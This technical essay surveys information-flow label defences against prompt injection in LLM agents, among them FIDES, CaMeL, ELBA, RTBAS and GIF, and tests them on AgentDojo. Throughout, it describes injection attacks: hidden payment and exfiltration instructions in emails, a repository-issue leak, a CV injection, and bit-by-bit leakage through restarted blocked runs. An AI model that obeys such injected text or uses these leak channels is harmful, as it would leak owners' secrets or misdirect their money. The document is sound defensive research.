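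The whole output has to inherit the label because any token in the context may influence any token in the output. In an ordinary program, a line such as "tax = 0.2 × amount" shows that the tax depends only on the amount. A language model has no comparable line showing what each word it writes depends on. If it proposes a payment to an account number that appears in the trusted ledger, it may have copied the number from there, but the stranger's email may still have determined which row it copied or how much to pay. Asking the model where the number came from wouldn't rule this out, because the email could influence that answer too.

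*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes separating these flows inside a model as a research challenge. Until someone solves it, an output can safely get a lower label only if the model receives less input. Costa and colleagues mention a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that does this by identifying the messages that influence a response and generating the response again from those messages alone.

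### The stranger's email and the ledger

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. The integrity rule allows a consequential action only if the tool call and all its arguments are trusted. The confidentiality rule allows a tool to send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it. Suppose the firm applies the integrity rule to payments and the confidentiality rule to emails.

The owner tells the assistant to deal with today's post, so the context starts as (trusted, public). The assistant reads the stranger's email, which raises the context to (untrusted, public). It then looks up the sender in the ledger, and the context becomes (untrusted, secret). The email contains hidden instructions to pay the invoice for 240 and to reply with a list of what each customer owes. The assistant proposes both actions, which inherit the label (untrusted, secret).

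The confidentiality rule blocks the reply because secret data may not flow to an outsider. The integrity rule blocks the payment because a payment has to be trusted. The outcome depends on what the assistant has read:

| What the assistant has read | Label of its next action | Email to the stranger | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's request only | (trusted, public) | Allowed | Allowed |
| Stranger's email | (untrusted, public) | Allowed | Blocked |
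| Ledger | (trusted, secret) | Blocked | Allowed |
| Stranger's email and ledger | (untrusted, secret) | Blocked | Blocked |

Microsoft describes a real attack that corresponds to the last row. An outsider posted an issue in a public code repository, asking for information from a private one. A coding assistant with access to both repositories handled the issue and published the private information as a comment. Labels would have marked the assistant's context as untrusted and private, and the policy would have blocked the public comment.

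In the second row of the table, the stranger can still make the assistant send an email, because the confidentiality rule limits only what the email can reveal. An email with the text "we accept your offer" reveals no secrets but could cost the firm a lot of money. The firm could apply the integrity rule to emails as well, but then the assistant could never answer a stranger without approval.

The third row allows payments based on the secret ledger, although the payee learns the amount and the reference text. Costa and colleagues justify such exceptions with robust declassification, the principle that an attacker can't trigger the release of secret data. Only the owner's request and the firm's own records influenced the payment, so one can assume the owner intended whatever it reveals.

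Microsoft's sample policy for posting to a Teams channel uses the same idea. It allows any post from a trusted context. It allows a post from an untrusted context if every member of the channel may read the content. Otherwise, the user decides after seeing a list of the people who would gain access. The policy's weakness is that it treats every release from a trusted context as intended, even though a model can make mistakes without an attacker. If Alex's company counted emails between colleagues as trusted, a similar email policy would let the agent send Marco the sales figures. Applying both rules to every outgoing message would prevent this.

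Labels also block legitimate work. The paper supplier's genuine invoice for 1,800 arrives by email too, so the integrity rule blocks its payment along with the stranger's. Designs such as FIDES and CaMeL reorganise the agent's work to avoid many of these refusals.

### What the check guarantees

If the labels are correct and the check covers every action, the assistant never makes a payment that it chose after reading untrusted text, and it never sends outsiders any text it wrote after reading secret data.

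Neither guarantee depends on how the model behaves. The enforcement layer computes labels from the sources of the data, not from the model's wording, so the model cannot lower a label by rephrasing. The model can choose what to read next, but reading can only raise the context's label. The layer therefore refuses the same actions whether the model has made a mistake or an injected instruction has taken complete control of it, and the owner can replace the model without changing the rules.

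A permitted action can still be wrong. For example, the assistant can pay the wrong supplier even with only the ledger in its context. The guarantees fail if a source has the wrong label, for instance if the firm marks its whole inbox as trusted.

### Leaks through the choice of action

Secret data can leak even if it never appears in a message, because it can affect whether the agent sends a message or which one it sends. Denning calls a direct transfer of data an explicit flow and this kind of influence an implicit flow. In her example, "if a = 0 then b := c", c flows explicitly into b when a is zero. Information about a flows implicitly into b whether or not a is zero, because an unchanged b can reveal that a was not zero.

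Suppose the assistant chooses between two prewritten replies, "we will decide this week" and "we will decide next month", and sends the first only if the ledger shows plenty of cash. Both texts are public and neither contains a figure from the ledger, but an outsider who knows the rule can infer something about the firm's cash from the reply. A system that labels the text separately from the decision to send it would allow either reply.

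The remedy is to add the decision's label to the message's label. Denning credits the idea to Fenton, who put a label on the program counter, which keeps track of a computer's next instruction. The simple agent loop already does this, because the choice of tool inherits the label of the whole context.

Leaks through inaction are harder to stop. Suppose a firm has an empty, public shared notes file, and its assistant follows instructions that a stranger emails on two successive days. On Monday, the assistant reads the ledger and writes "fine" in the notes file if the firm has plenty of cash and leaves the file alone otherwise. On Tuesday, in a new conversation, it opens the file and emails the stranger if it is still empty.

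If the firm has plenty of cash, Monday's note makes the file secret, and the assistant sends no email on Tuesday. If the firm is short of cash, nobody has written to the file, so it stays public and the assistant sends the email. The stranger then learns from the email that the firm is short of cash, even though the enforcement layer updated every label by the rules. Denning describes the same leak, which Fenton discovered, between two processes that run one after the other and share a variable.

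One remedy is to raise the file's label on Monday whether or not the assistant writes to it. For ordinary programs, Denning proposed that a compiler find where this is necessary and insert the extra label updates. In *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, Denning and Denning developed a related check that lets a compiler verify a program's flows before it runs. But an agent that decides each step as it goes has no complete program to analyse. The enforcement layer can instead forbid an agent with a secret context from writing to public files. The notes file then stays empty in both cases, so Tuesday's email reveals nothing.

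### Explicit secrecy and noninterference

Costa and colleagues prove that taint tracking can enforce explicit secrecy, which covers only direct flows. Take the steps of any run, complete or partial, and let g be their combined effect on the stored data. Explicit secrecy requires that

$$d_1 =_{\text{public}} d_2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad g(d_1) =_{\text{public}} g(d_2)$$

If two sets of stored data have the same public contents, their public contents must still match after the same steps are run on each. The two prewritten replies pass this test because the step "send the first reply" has the same public effect whatever the ledger contains. The test doesn't cover why the agent took that step.

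Noninterference does. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, define it for groups of users who give commands to a shared system. Group G does not interfere with another group if, for every sequence of commands w and every user u in the other group,

$$[\![w]\!]_u = [\![p_G(w)]\!]_u$$

The left side is what u sees after all the commands, and the right side is what u sees after the same sequence with G's commands deleted. For example, if the commands that create, change or delete a file don't interfere with a user, and the file didn't exist at the start, the file will always appear nonexistent to that user.

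For the invoice assistant, noninterference means that changing the ledger would not change anything the stranger sees, including whether an email arrives. For integrity, it means that deleting every email from a stranger would not change which payments the assistant makes.

Costa and colleagues consider noninterference too restrictive for practical agents because, once a tool has read secret data, it would essentially forbid any tool with publicly visible effects. They argue that explicit secrecy and rules on which actions may happen are together enough to stop most practical prompt injections. This is plausible when the attacker wants a long document, since a choice between two actions reveals only one bit.

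The argument is weaker for short secrets and for leaks that an attacker can repeat. Fourteen yes-or-no answers are enough to reveal a four-digit number, and a refusal can serve as an answer. Denning warned in 1976 that a program could encode a secret number by deliberately breaking the rules that many times, so that its owner could read the number from the log of aborted operations. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found a similar problem in CaMeL, where a loop outside the label tracking restarts blocked runs. Whether the policy blocks a run can reveal one bit of a secret, and the loop lets an attacker collect the bits one at a time.

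### Noninterference for a random model

Garby and colleagues developed the LLMbda calculus, a small formal programming language for writing agents. It extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language built from functions, with operations that send a message to a model, receive a response and run any code the response contains. Every value, the conversation with the model and the program counter all have labels.

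A program may send a message only if the program counter's label may flow to the conversation's label. The conversation's label then rises to include the message's label. If a program always sends a secret value, the conversation becomes secret in every run, so the change in label reveals nothing. If it sends a message only when a secret is true, the calculus stops it from sending that message in a public conversation, because whether the message was sent would reveal the secret. Code in a response runs with the conversation's label on the program counter, so nothing the code computes can have a lower label.

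Goguen and Meseguer's definition compares what a user sees in two runs. A language model usually picks its words at random, so two runs can differ even with identical inputs. Costa and colleagues avoid the problem in their proof by assuming the model is deterministic.

Noninterference for a random model has to compare the probabilities of everything the observer can see, not just which outputs are possible. Suppose the assistant's reply contains the word "soon" with probability 0.9 if the firm has plenty of cash, and with probability 0.5 if it doesn't. The assistant could include or omit the word in both cases, but ten replies in a row that contain it are about 357 times as likely if the firm has plenty of cash.

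Blocked runs complicate the comparison. Suppose the model chooses "soon" or "later" with equal probability, and the enforcement layer blocks "soon" only if the firm is short of cash, which is the secret. Among the runs that finish, "later" then has a probability of 100% if the firm is short of cash and 50% if it isn't, although the secret affects only whether a run finishes. Most noninterference guarantees tolerate that kind of influence. Garby and colleagues first tried comparing only the runs that finish, but concluded that this was the wrong definition.

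Their final definition allows probability to disappear into blocked or endless runs but not to move from one visible outcome to another. Let μ and ν be the probabilities of the visible outcomes for two values of the secret. They are compatible if there is a single assignment ω with

$$\mu(o) \le \omega(o), \quad \nu(o) \le \omega(o) \ \text{ for every outcome } o, \qquad \sum_o \omega(o) \le 1$$

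In the example with the blocked word, ω can give "soon" and "later" a probability of 0.5 each, so the two cases are compatible. If the probability of "soon" were 0.9 in one case and 0.5 in the other, ω would have to give "soon" at least 0.9 and "later" at least 0.5. These add up to 1.4, which is more than 1, so this correctly counts as a leak under the definition.

Compatible distributions can differ, but their statistical distance is at most the average probability that a run doesn't finish. If 1% of runs fail to finish in each case, the distance is at most 0.01, and if every run finishes, the distributions are identical.

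Garby and colleagues prove that every program in the calculus meets this definition, including agents that run code written by the model. Their proof constructs a second version of the program, which skips each computation as soon as its label rises above what the observer may see. This version behaves the same for both values of the secret and produces each visible outcome at least as often as the original. Its probabilities can therefore serve as ω. The proof checker Lean has verified the argument.

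The proof treats the model as a fixed probability distribution over responses to each conversation, and assumes nothing about which responses are likely. It therefore covers a model trained to leak secrets, but not a model service that secretly carries information from one conversation to the next.

The theorem applies to programs that don't use endorsement, the deliberate marking of untrusted data as trusted. A second theorem shows that endorsement can't weaken the protection of secrets, but it doesn't cover integrity. In Garby and colleagues' tests on simulated banking tasks, attacks on an agent that could endorse data succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs, both with GPT-5.2. Without endorsement, attacks succeeded in none of 864 runs, but those runs used only the two models that had also resisted every attack when endorsement was allowed.

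## How labelled agents remain able to do their work

Reading can only raise a context's label, so after an hour of ordinary work the invoice assistant may be unable to pay anyone or email outsiders without asking the owner. Security engineers call this label creep.

Splitting the work among several agents slows label creep, because each agent has its own context. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured the effect in a simulator without a language model. In most of their experiments, each simulated task had 20 tool calls, some of which returned sensitive data, and an agent that received such data kept the sensitive label until the task ended. Using more agents reduced the share of calls that carried the label. The share was also lower when agents messaged each other directly than when a coordinator relayed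 every message, because the coordinator also picked up every agent's labels. With four sensitive calls out of 20, the difference was about 5 percentage points.

A drawback of direct links is that the number to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents. Even the best arrangement left harmless calls with a sensitive label. Gregory and colleagues conclude that agents also need a controlled way to lower labels.

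### AgentDojo

Builders of labelled agents mostly test them on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging app Slack. It also has 36 injection tasks, each of which is something an attacker wants the agent to do. The tester hides the attacker's instructions in data that the agent will read, and pairs every user task with every injection task from the same setting. The Slack setting, for example, has 21 user tasks and 5 injection tasks, which makes 105 pairs. Testers measure the share of user tasks the agent completes and the share of attacks that succeed.

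AgentDojo doesn't come with labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. Their labels therefore match the benchmark's attacks exactly, which a firm that labels its own data can't count on.

The scoring also has flaws. Costa and colleagues found that it counted some attacks as successful even though the policy had blocked the action. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) describe the opposite error in *GIF*. An agent sent an email to the attacker's address, but the benchmark recorded a failed attack because the email lacked the text the attacker had asked for.

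### Keeping untrusted text out of the context

FIDES, the agent design by Costa and colleagues, keeps the context's label from rising by hiding the data that would raise it from the model. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to pay the paper supplier's latest invoice.

1. The assistant fetches the email. Its text is untrusted and the context is trusted, so FIDES stores the text in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name.
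2. The assistant asks a second model to find the total in that variable. This isolated model has no tools, and its answer goes into another variable, which is also untrusted.
3. The assistant calls the "pay" tool with the supplier's account from the ledger and the name of the second variable. FIDES replaces the name with 1,800 and checks the label of each part of the call.

The choice of tool and the payee's account are trusted, but the amount isn't. A policy that requires every argument to be trusted would still refuse the payment, while one that requires trust only for the tool and the payee's account would allow it. Hidden text in the email could then change the amount, up to the spending cap, but it couldn't redirect the money to another account.

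Separating a privileged model from an isolated one goes back to a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison. FIDES hides data from the model only when the data's label would raise the context's label, so the model can still read everything else. This keeps the guarantee of ordinary label tracking, because text the model never receives can't influence what it writes.

The assistant sometimes needs information from a hidden email to decide what to do next. If the owner says "deal with today's post", for example, it needs to know whether an email is an invoice. FIDES can restrict the isolated model's answer to yes or no, or to a short list such as "pay", "forward" and "ignore", and then reveal that answer to the assistant. The label records the answer's type as well as its source, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no while rejecting untrusted free text. A yes or no lets an attacker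 influence only one bit, which is far too little to contain an instruction.

Restricting an output to one bit limits how many outcomes an attacker can choose between, but not how much harm each one does. In David C's example, a job applicant hides text in a CV, and the screening system answers "suitable" or "unsuitable". The applicant only needs to change that answer.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in 2025 with GPT-4o, an older model. 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without label checks, but none succeeded against either that agent or FIDES when the checks were on. The first three rows of the table give the share of tasks completed without an attack. The last row gives the share of tasks in which the agent must read data before it can know which steps to take.

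| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| Tasks whose steps depend on data | 5.0% | 10.0% | 43.8% | 42.9% |

FIDES recovered some of the task completion lost to the checks, except in the travel setting. The checks blocked little there because most travel tools may run in an untrusted context, and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, and its average lead over the ordinary agent with checks across the four settings grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

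Not every completed task shows that the design worked. One banking task asks the agent to change the password if it finds a suspicious transaction. The agent judged a payment suspicious because of its size, without opening the untrusted descriptions, and changed the password. The benchmark counted this as a success. The tests also left out restricted answers, such as yes or no, because few AgentDojo tasks need them, so the results don't show how well such answers work in practice.

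### Writing the plan first

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, a system in which the model writes a complete program before it reads any outside data. For the supplier's invoice, the program could look up the supplier in the ledger, fetch its latest email, have an isolated model extract the total, and pay that total to the account in the ledger. An interpreter runs the program and attaches to each value a record, called a capability, of where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against the policy.

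Hidden text in the email can't add a step, because the whole program is written before anyone opens the email, but it can still change the total, as in FIDES. The program must also already contain a branch for every case it needs to handle. If the supplier writes that it has split the invoice in two and no branch covers this, the program can't handle it. A FIDES agent can adapt, because it chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one.

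The guarantee also depends on the interpreter. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises using a restricted form of Python, because Python's exceptions and loose handling of data types make it hard to establish where information can flow. It recommends a smaller language with bounded loops and simple conditions. Garby and colleagues found a leak through restarted runs, which shows that the code around the interpreter matters too.

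Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's Slack tasks with newer models and compared it with their system, ELBA. An ELBA agent writes short programs in Haskell, a language that can reject a program containing a forbidden kind of action before the program runs. An existing Haskell library tracks the labels. The agent can hand untrusted data to a subagent, which reads the data, writes the next program and returns a sealed result. This lets the plan adapt without raising the first agent's label. The table gives the number of tasks completed out of 21 when there was no attack.

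| Model | CaMeL, no label policy | CaMeL, label policy | ELBA, no label policy | ELBA, label policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15 | 5 | 18 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 | 6 | 16 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

Across the four models, the label policy reduced the number of tasks completed from 61 of 84 to 20 for CaMeL, and from 64 to 37 for ELBA. Labels therefore still reduce how many tasks agents complete, even with better models. ELBA's developers ran this comparison, and it used only 21 tasks. But ELBA also completed more tasks in every setting with attacks, 40 to 52 of 105 compared with CaMeL's 22 to 30. ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL because it calls the model again whenever it has to react to data.

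All four models resisted every standard AgentDojo attack even without a label policy, so these attacks no longer show whether labels add any protection to such models. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated an attack that always takes over the subagent. Whenever the subagent received the attacker's text, they deleted the subagent's real instructions, leaving only the attacker's.

Zhou and colleagues ran 735 such tests per model. Without the label policy, the attacker reached the goal in 16% of runs with GPT-5.4 and 42% with Opus 4.7. With the policy, no attack succeeded, though this result relies on their manual check of 29 runs that the benchmark had scored wrongly. The share of user tasks completed fell from 67–76% without the policy to 40–48% with it. These tests are a better check of a label system than the standard attacks are, because the system's guarantee is supposed to hold however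 badly the model behaves.

### Dropping the labels of irrelevant data

Ordinary label tracking assumes that everything in the context influenced the next action, though much of it may have had no effect. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), which presents a rival tracker to FIDES called NeuroTaint, reports a test with 140 cases in which data from a source did not reach the action. FIDES wrongly flagged 94 of them, and NeuroTaint flagged one. In the same paper, FIDES missed 25 of 30 real flows between sessions or agents, which suggests that the version tested didn't carry labels that far.

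Permissive propagation, by Siddiqui and colleagues, regenerates a response from only the documents that influenced it, so it first has to search for those documents. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the number of sets of documents to try doubles with each added document. Even the optimised version needs 16 to 64 extra model calls when there are four to six levels of labels.

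RTBAS, by Zhong and colleagues, replaces this search with one screening step. A screener marks the parts of the conversation that matter for the next action, and RTBAS deletes the rest from the model's input. The model proposes an action based on what remains, and the action gets the join of the remaining labels. If this label violates the policy, RTBAS asks the user.

Because the screener deletes an email before the model reads it, a wrongly deleted email can't influence the action directly. The mistake may lead to a worse action, but the label is still correct for the text the model has read. The screener has read everything, though, so an attacker's email could influence what it deletes. If it deletes a ledger note saying that the owner disputes an invoice, the assistant may pay the invoice from a context that contains only trusted data. The proof that untrusted data had no influence therefore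 doesn't cover the screener's choice of what to delete.

Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One uses a second language model to judge which pieces of text matter. The other is a small neural network that works from attention scores, which estimate how much worse the model's prediction would be without a given piece of text. These scores are informative but imprecise. In conversations with a Claude model, on a scale where the most influential token scores 1, at least 74% of the scores for data that didn't matter were below 0.2, but so were 44% of the scores for data that did matter. A simple cut-off at 0.2 would therefore miss many real influences.

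In results from 2025, RTBAS stopped every AgentDojo attack that violated its policies and lost about 2% of task success under attack. These results aren't directly comparable with those of FIDES, though they seem much better, because RTBAS can ask the user about a doubtful call, while FIDES refused such calls in its tests.

Other methods leave the whole context in place and drop only the labels that seem irrelevant. Dropping the wrong label is more dangerous here, because the model has read the untrusted text and the action no longer carries that text's label. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs flow into each tool call. With a Qwen3-8B agent on AgentDojo, it removed half of the unnecessary labels and missed a real flow in 3.9% of episodes. Combined with a policy like that of FIDES, it blocked all 34 attack calls. With so few calls, the true rate of attacks getting through could still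 be as high as 8%, at 95% confidence, and these attackers weren't trying to fool the estimate.

### Measuring influence in bits

An ordinary label can't express how much an input influenced an output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing fixed labels with soft ones that indicate how much information an output contains about each input. Geometric Information Flow (GIF), the method by Štorek and colleagues, calculates such a figure.

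A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Suppose a small random disturbance U were added to the embeddings of one passage, such as the stranger's email, and let Y be the next token the model writes. GIF defines the flow from the passage as the mutual information I(U; Y), the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about U. If the passage has no effect on Y, the flow is zero.

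Calculating this exactly would require averaging over all possible disturbances. GIF instead treats the model as linear close to the actual text:

$$M = J^\top W^\top F\,W J, \qquad F = \operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^\top$$

J describes how the passage's embeddings affect the model's hidden state, W converts the hidden state into a score for each possible next token, and F describes how a change in these scores shifts the probabilities p. The eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of M then measure how strongly the output reacts to a disturbance in each independent direction. If τ is the variance of the disturbance, the flow estimate is

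$$\text{GIF} = \tfrac12 \sum_i \log_2(1+\tau\lambda_i)$$

If τλ is 3 in one direction and zero in all others, for example, the estimate is ½ log₂ 4, or 1 bit.

Štorek and colleagues prove that the true flow I(U; Y) is at most this estimate plus an error that shrinks faster than τ as the disturbance gets smaller. The proof first compares the disturbed output with the undisturbed output instead of the average output, which can only increase the result. It then approximates the difference with a quadratic formula based on M. The proof assumes that the model's response is smooth near the actual text, and the proof assistant Lean has verified it.

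This guarantee covers tiny disturbances, but an attacker can replace the whole email. If the model is choosing between two tokens, the reaction λ is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the first token. This product is 0.25 when the tokens are equally likely and about 0.001 when one has a probability of 99.9%. An assistant that copies a stranger's account number with near certainty could therefore show almost no flow in bits, even though the number comes entirely from the email. However, near certainty reduces the figures for all passages by the same factor, so it doesn't change which passage ranks highest. Štorek and colleagues detect attacks using the rankings, not the absolute figures.

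The GIF paper tested its method on six open-weight models, including Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS. It measured how well the 50 highest-ranked tokens separated successful attacks from other runs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. On AgentDojo, GIF averaged 0.91 and the paper's own reconstruction of RTBAS's attention method averaged 0.84. On AgentDAM, a benchmark for privacy leaks in browser tasks, GIF scored 0.75 and the reconstruction scored 0.57. Both tests assumed that the checker already knew which tokens belonged to the attack or the private data.

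A real checker lacks this information, so Štorek and colleagues gave the one to three most influential passages to a language model, which allowed or denied the action. This worked about as well as giving the same model the full record, or better, and on AgentDojo it used about a third as many tokens. The proof doesn't cover the language model's decision. If a large model's internals are secret, a small model can measure the influence in its place. This substitution hardly changed the results in the tests, but the theorem then applies to the small model, not the large one.

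### Asking a person or writing an exception

Even a perfect measure of influence wouldn't remove a correct label. If the supplier's email determines the amount of a payment, the amount is untrusted, and someone has to decide whether to accept it. Accepting it is an endorsement, which is a decision to raise the trust in data. A decision to allow the release of a secret is called a declassification.

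The simplest method is to ask the user for confirmation. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user tells an agent to look up a recipe and buy any special ingredients. The shopping list necessarily depends on the web page, so the user should confirm it. But people who receive too many requests stop reading them. Zhong and colleagues criticize OpenAI's GPTs for this reason, because they asked for confirmation before every tool call.

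Prudentia, a 2026 extension of FIDES, tries to reduce the number of approval requests by looking for plans that need few of them and by letting the user endorse a piece of data once instead of approving every action based on it. *APPA* (2026) keeps the strict labels. After a refusal, it searches a list of policy changes registered in advance for one that lets the task continue.

A written rule can replace the question. The firm could treat an invoice amount as trusted if it matches an open purchase order in the ledger, and close the order after payment. The paper supplier's invoice for 1,800 would then pass, while the stranger's invoice for 240 would fail because nobody ordered a directory listing. An attacker could at most get the firm to pay a real order too early. This is safer than letting a model decide whether the email looks genuine, because the rule compares the untrusted amount with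 a record that outsiders can't change.

Costa and colleagues mention a looser rule that would mark a document as trusted if a prompt-injection detector finds nothing in it. They warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee. The label system would still apply its rules correctly, but it would treat every attack the detector missed as trusted data.

Garby and colleagues also had to relax the protection for some types of banking task. In their language, the programmer must write each exception explicitly, so a reviewer can find them all. Where an exception applies, security depends on the person or rule that made the decision.

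### Tasks that untrusted text has to steer

The main objection to all these designs is that useful agents often have to act on what outsiders write, and a critic can fairly say that labels protect such agents by stopping them from doing their job. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives the example of an agent that has to follow external documentation. A programming agent can't install a package if it isn't allowed to follow the package's instructions. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user often asks the agent to read a file and do what it says, and FIDES blocked most of these tasks, as it was designed to. More than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks depend on data in this way.

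Zhou and colleagues reply that a strict check is useful even if it often blocks harmless actions, because it never allows an action that breaks the policy. People therefore need to review only the actions it blocks. This is a good argument for a firm that would otherwise approve every payment by hand. It is weaker for a firm whose agent already works without supervision, because the check would add work. That firm has to weigh the extra work against the risk of attacks, which current models usually, but not always, resist.

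Defenders can also let untrusted text influence some actions but not others. ELBA's Slack policy, for example, lowers a subagent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the data it has read. Under the same principle, a stranger's email may prompt the invoice assistant to send the stranger a public price list, but not to pay an invoice. The programming agent could similarly install the package in a separate environment with no secret keys and no access to other files.

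This answers the objection for tasks that need only an outsider's privileges. It doesn't help when the outsider's text is supposed to trigger something the outsider may not do alone, such as shortlisting a job applicant or refunding a customer. Labels can show that the applicant's words led to the shortlisting, but that is also true when the application is honest. To tell honest applications from dishonest ones, someone has to check the claims in the CV against a source the applicant doesn't control.

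## Combining barrier constraints and labels in one check

The invoice assistant needs both kinds of check. The simplest combination runs one check after the other and blocks any action that fails either. This is enough if the checks can only allow or block an action. If the enforcement layer can also correct actions, the two checks affect each other. A payment that fails the label check can use up money meant for other payments, and the size of a correction can reveal secret data.

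### One state with two parts

The combined layer tracks a pair (x, ℓ), where x is the measured state, such as the day's total, and ℓ is the label of the agent's context. If the agent's action u executes and returns a result labelled ℓ_result, the pair changes to

$$x_{\text{next}} = f(x,u), \qquad \ell_{\text{next}} = \ell \sqcup \ell_{\text{result}}$$

Here f is the system model. The layer lets the action execute only if

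$$h(f(x,u)) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ell_u \sqsubseteq P(u)$$

The action has the label ℓ_u, and P(u) is the highest label that the policy accepts for this tool and recipient. For a payment, P(u) could be (trusted, secret), and for an email to a stranger, it could be (untrusted, public).

Reading an email changes ℓ but not x. The day's total returns to zero at midnight, while the context's label stays raised until someone lowers it or a new conversation starts. The two parts also need different scopes. The firm's conversations all spend from one bank account, so they must share one x, or two of them could spend 10,000 each. Each conversation has its own label, because an email read in one doesn't influence the others unless they exchange data. *APPA* divides its records this way, with a separate label for each agent's line of work and one append-only log of events shared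 by the whole tree of agents.

Costa and colleagues note that their label-checking loop could easily record past actions too, which would let a policy combine labels with a safety property of the whole sequence of actions. A daily cap is one such property. A barrier function corrects an action that would otherwise be refused for exceeding the cap.

The barrier's guarantee holds only if some available action always satisfies the barrier condition. The label policy blocks some actions, so combining the two checks can easily break the guarantee. Suppose the firm's current account must never fall below 1,000. It holds 1,500, and a debit of 800 is due at five o'clock. The account counts as safe only because the assistant can move money from savings before then. The assistant then reads a stranger's email, which makes its context untrusted, so the label policy blocks the transfer. At five o'clock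 the balance falls to 700, even though each check applied its rule correctly.

Raising a label can only remove actions, so the designer has to show that a suitable action exists at the highest label the context can reach. That action will then exist at every lower label too. Doing nothing is usually suitable. Where it isn't, as with the savings transfer, the enforcement layer can carry out the backup action itself, using a rule the owner wrote and only the bank's data as input. The context's label then doesn't matter, because the agent's context has no influence on the transfer.

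### Why labels don't fit a quadratic program

A quadratic program finds the nearest permitted action, so it needs a distance between any two actions and meaningful points between them. A payment of 1,500 lies between payments of 1,000 and 2,000, but nothing lies between the paper supplier's account and the stranger's. Suppose the software numbers the supplier 1, the courier 2 and the stranger 3, and the policy forbids 3. The nearest permitted number is 2, so the filter sends the courier the money meant for the stranger. With a different numbering, the supplier would receive it. It is better to refuse the payment than to redirect it to either of them.

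Labels have an order but no distances. "Secret" is above "public", but not by any amount. A designer could write "untrusted" as 0 and "trusted" as 1, but the solver improves an action by following slopes, and these numbers don't provide one. Cutting the stranger's payment from 240 to 239 doesn't change where the invoice came from or make the recipient slightly more authorised.

A barrier can limit how much an outsider learns, because that amount is a number, although whether the outsider may receive the data at all remains a yes-or-no question. GIF, the method by Štorek and colleagues, estimates how many bits flow from a passage into an output. *Quantifying Trade-Offs Between Stability and Goal-Obfuscation* (2026) studies a moving agent whose path reveals its goal. It treats an observer's belief about the goal as part of the state and uses probabilistic barrier functions to keep a measure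 of leakage within a set threshold with high probability. *Observer-Quotient Security* (2026) considers a defender who chooses actions such as padding or throttling to reduce leakage, subject to barrier conditions.

### The combined procedure

A layer that has to handle both kinds of choice can separate them:

1. Remove the tools, recipients and data sources that the label policy forbids.
2. For each remaining combination, correct the numerical arguments with a quadratic program.
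3. Compare the results using costs that the owner has set, and take the cheapest.
4. Round that action to the form in which it will execute, and test it against both rules.
5. If no action passes, refuse or ask the owner.

A problem with both yes-or-no choices and continuous numbers is called a mixed-integer problem. Two tools, five recipients and three data sources give at most 30 small quadratic programs, which a computer can solve easily. A batch of ten payments with four options each gives over a million programs. The layer should therefore choose only among options that the agent proposed or the owner registered in advance, which also stops it from inventing a recipient.

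The label check has to come first because a forbidden payment can otherwise distort the permitted ones. Suppose the firm has spent 6,000 today and γ is 0.5, so the next step may spend at most 2,000. In one conversation, the agent has read only the ledger and proposes paying 2,000 to the supplier and 1,000 to the courier. In another, it has read a stranger's email and proposes paying 900 for a directory listing. The layer handles all three payments as one batch.

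If the quadratic program runs first, with equal weights, it cuts each payment by 633.33, leaving 1,366.67 for the supplier, 366.67 for the courier and 266.67 for the stranger. The label check then removes the stranger's payment, but the email has still reduced the total paid to the firm's real creditors by 266.67. The untrusted email has influenced the amounts even though every executed payment has a trusted label. If the label check runs first, the program receives only the two trusted payments and returns 1,500 and 500, as it would have without the email.

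### A batch of invoices

Suppose the owner also lets the assistant schedule an invoice for tomorrow, when the cap leaves enough room. The supplier's email gives the amount as 2,600, but the purchase order in the ledger gives 2,000.

The label check removes the stranger's payment and rules out the email as a source, so the supplier's amount is 2,000. The layer can pay each of the two invoices today or tomorrow, which gives four combinations. The quadratic program changes the amounts only if both are scheduled for today, because the other combinations fit within the limit of 2,000. The owner has set the cost of a day's delay at 5% of the invoice. Part-payments lead to fees, so each unit of currency left unpaid costs 0.20.

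| Supplier | Courier | Paid today | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Today | 1,500 and 500 | 200 |
| Today | Tomorrow | 2,000 | 50 |
| Tomorrow | Today | 1,000 | 100 |
| Tomorrow | Tomorrow | Nothing | 150 |

The layer picks the second row. In the final test, the margin falls from 4,000 to 2,000, exactly the half that γ allows, and both payments come from trusted data. The supplier gets paid today and the courier tomorrow, and the owner gets a message about the directory listing and the extra 600 in the supplier's email.

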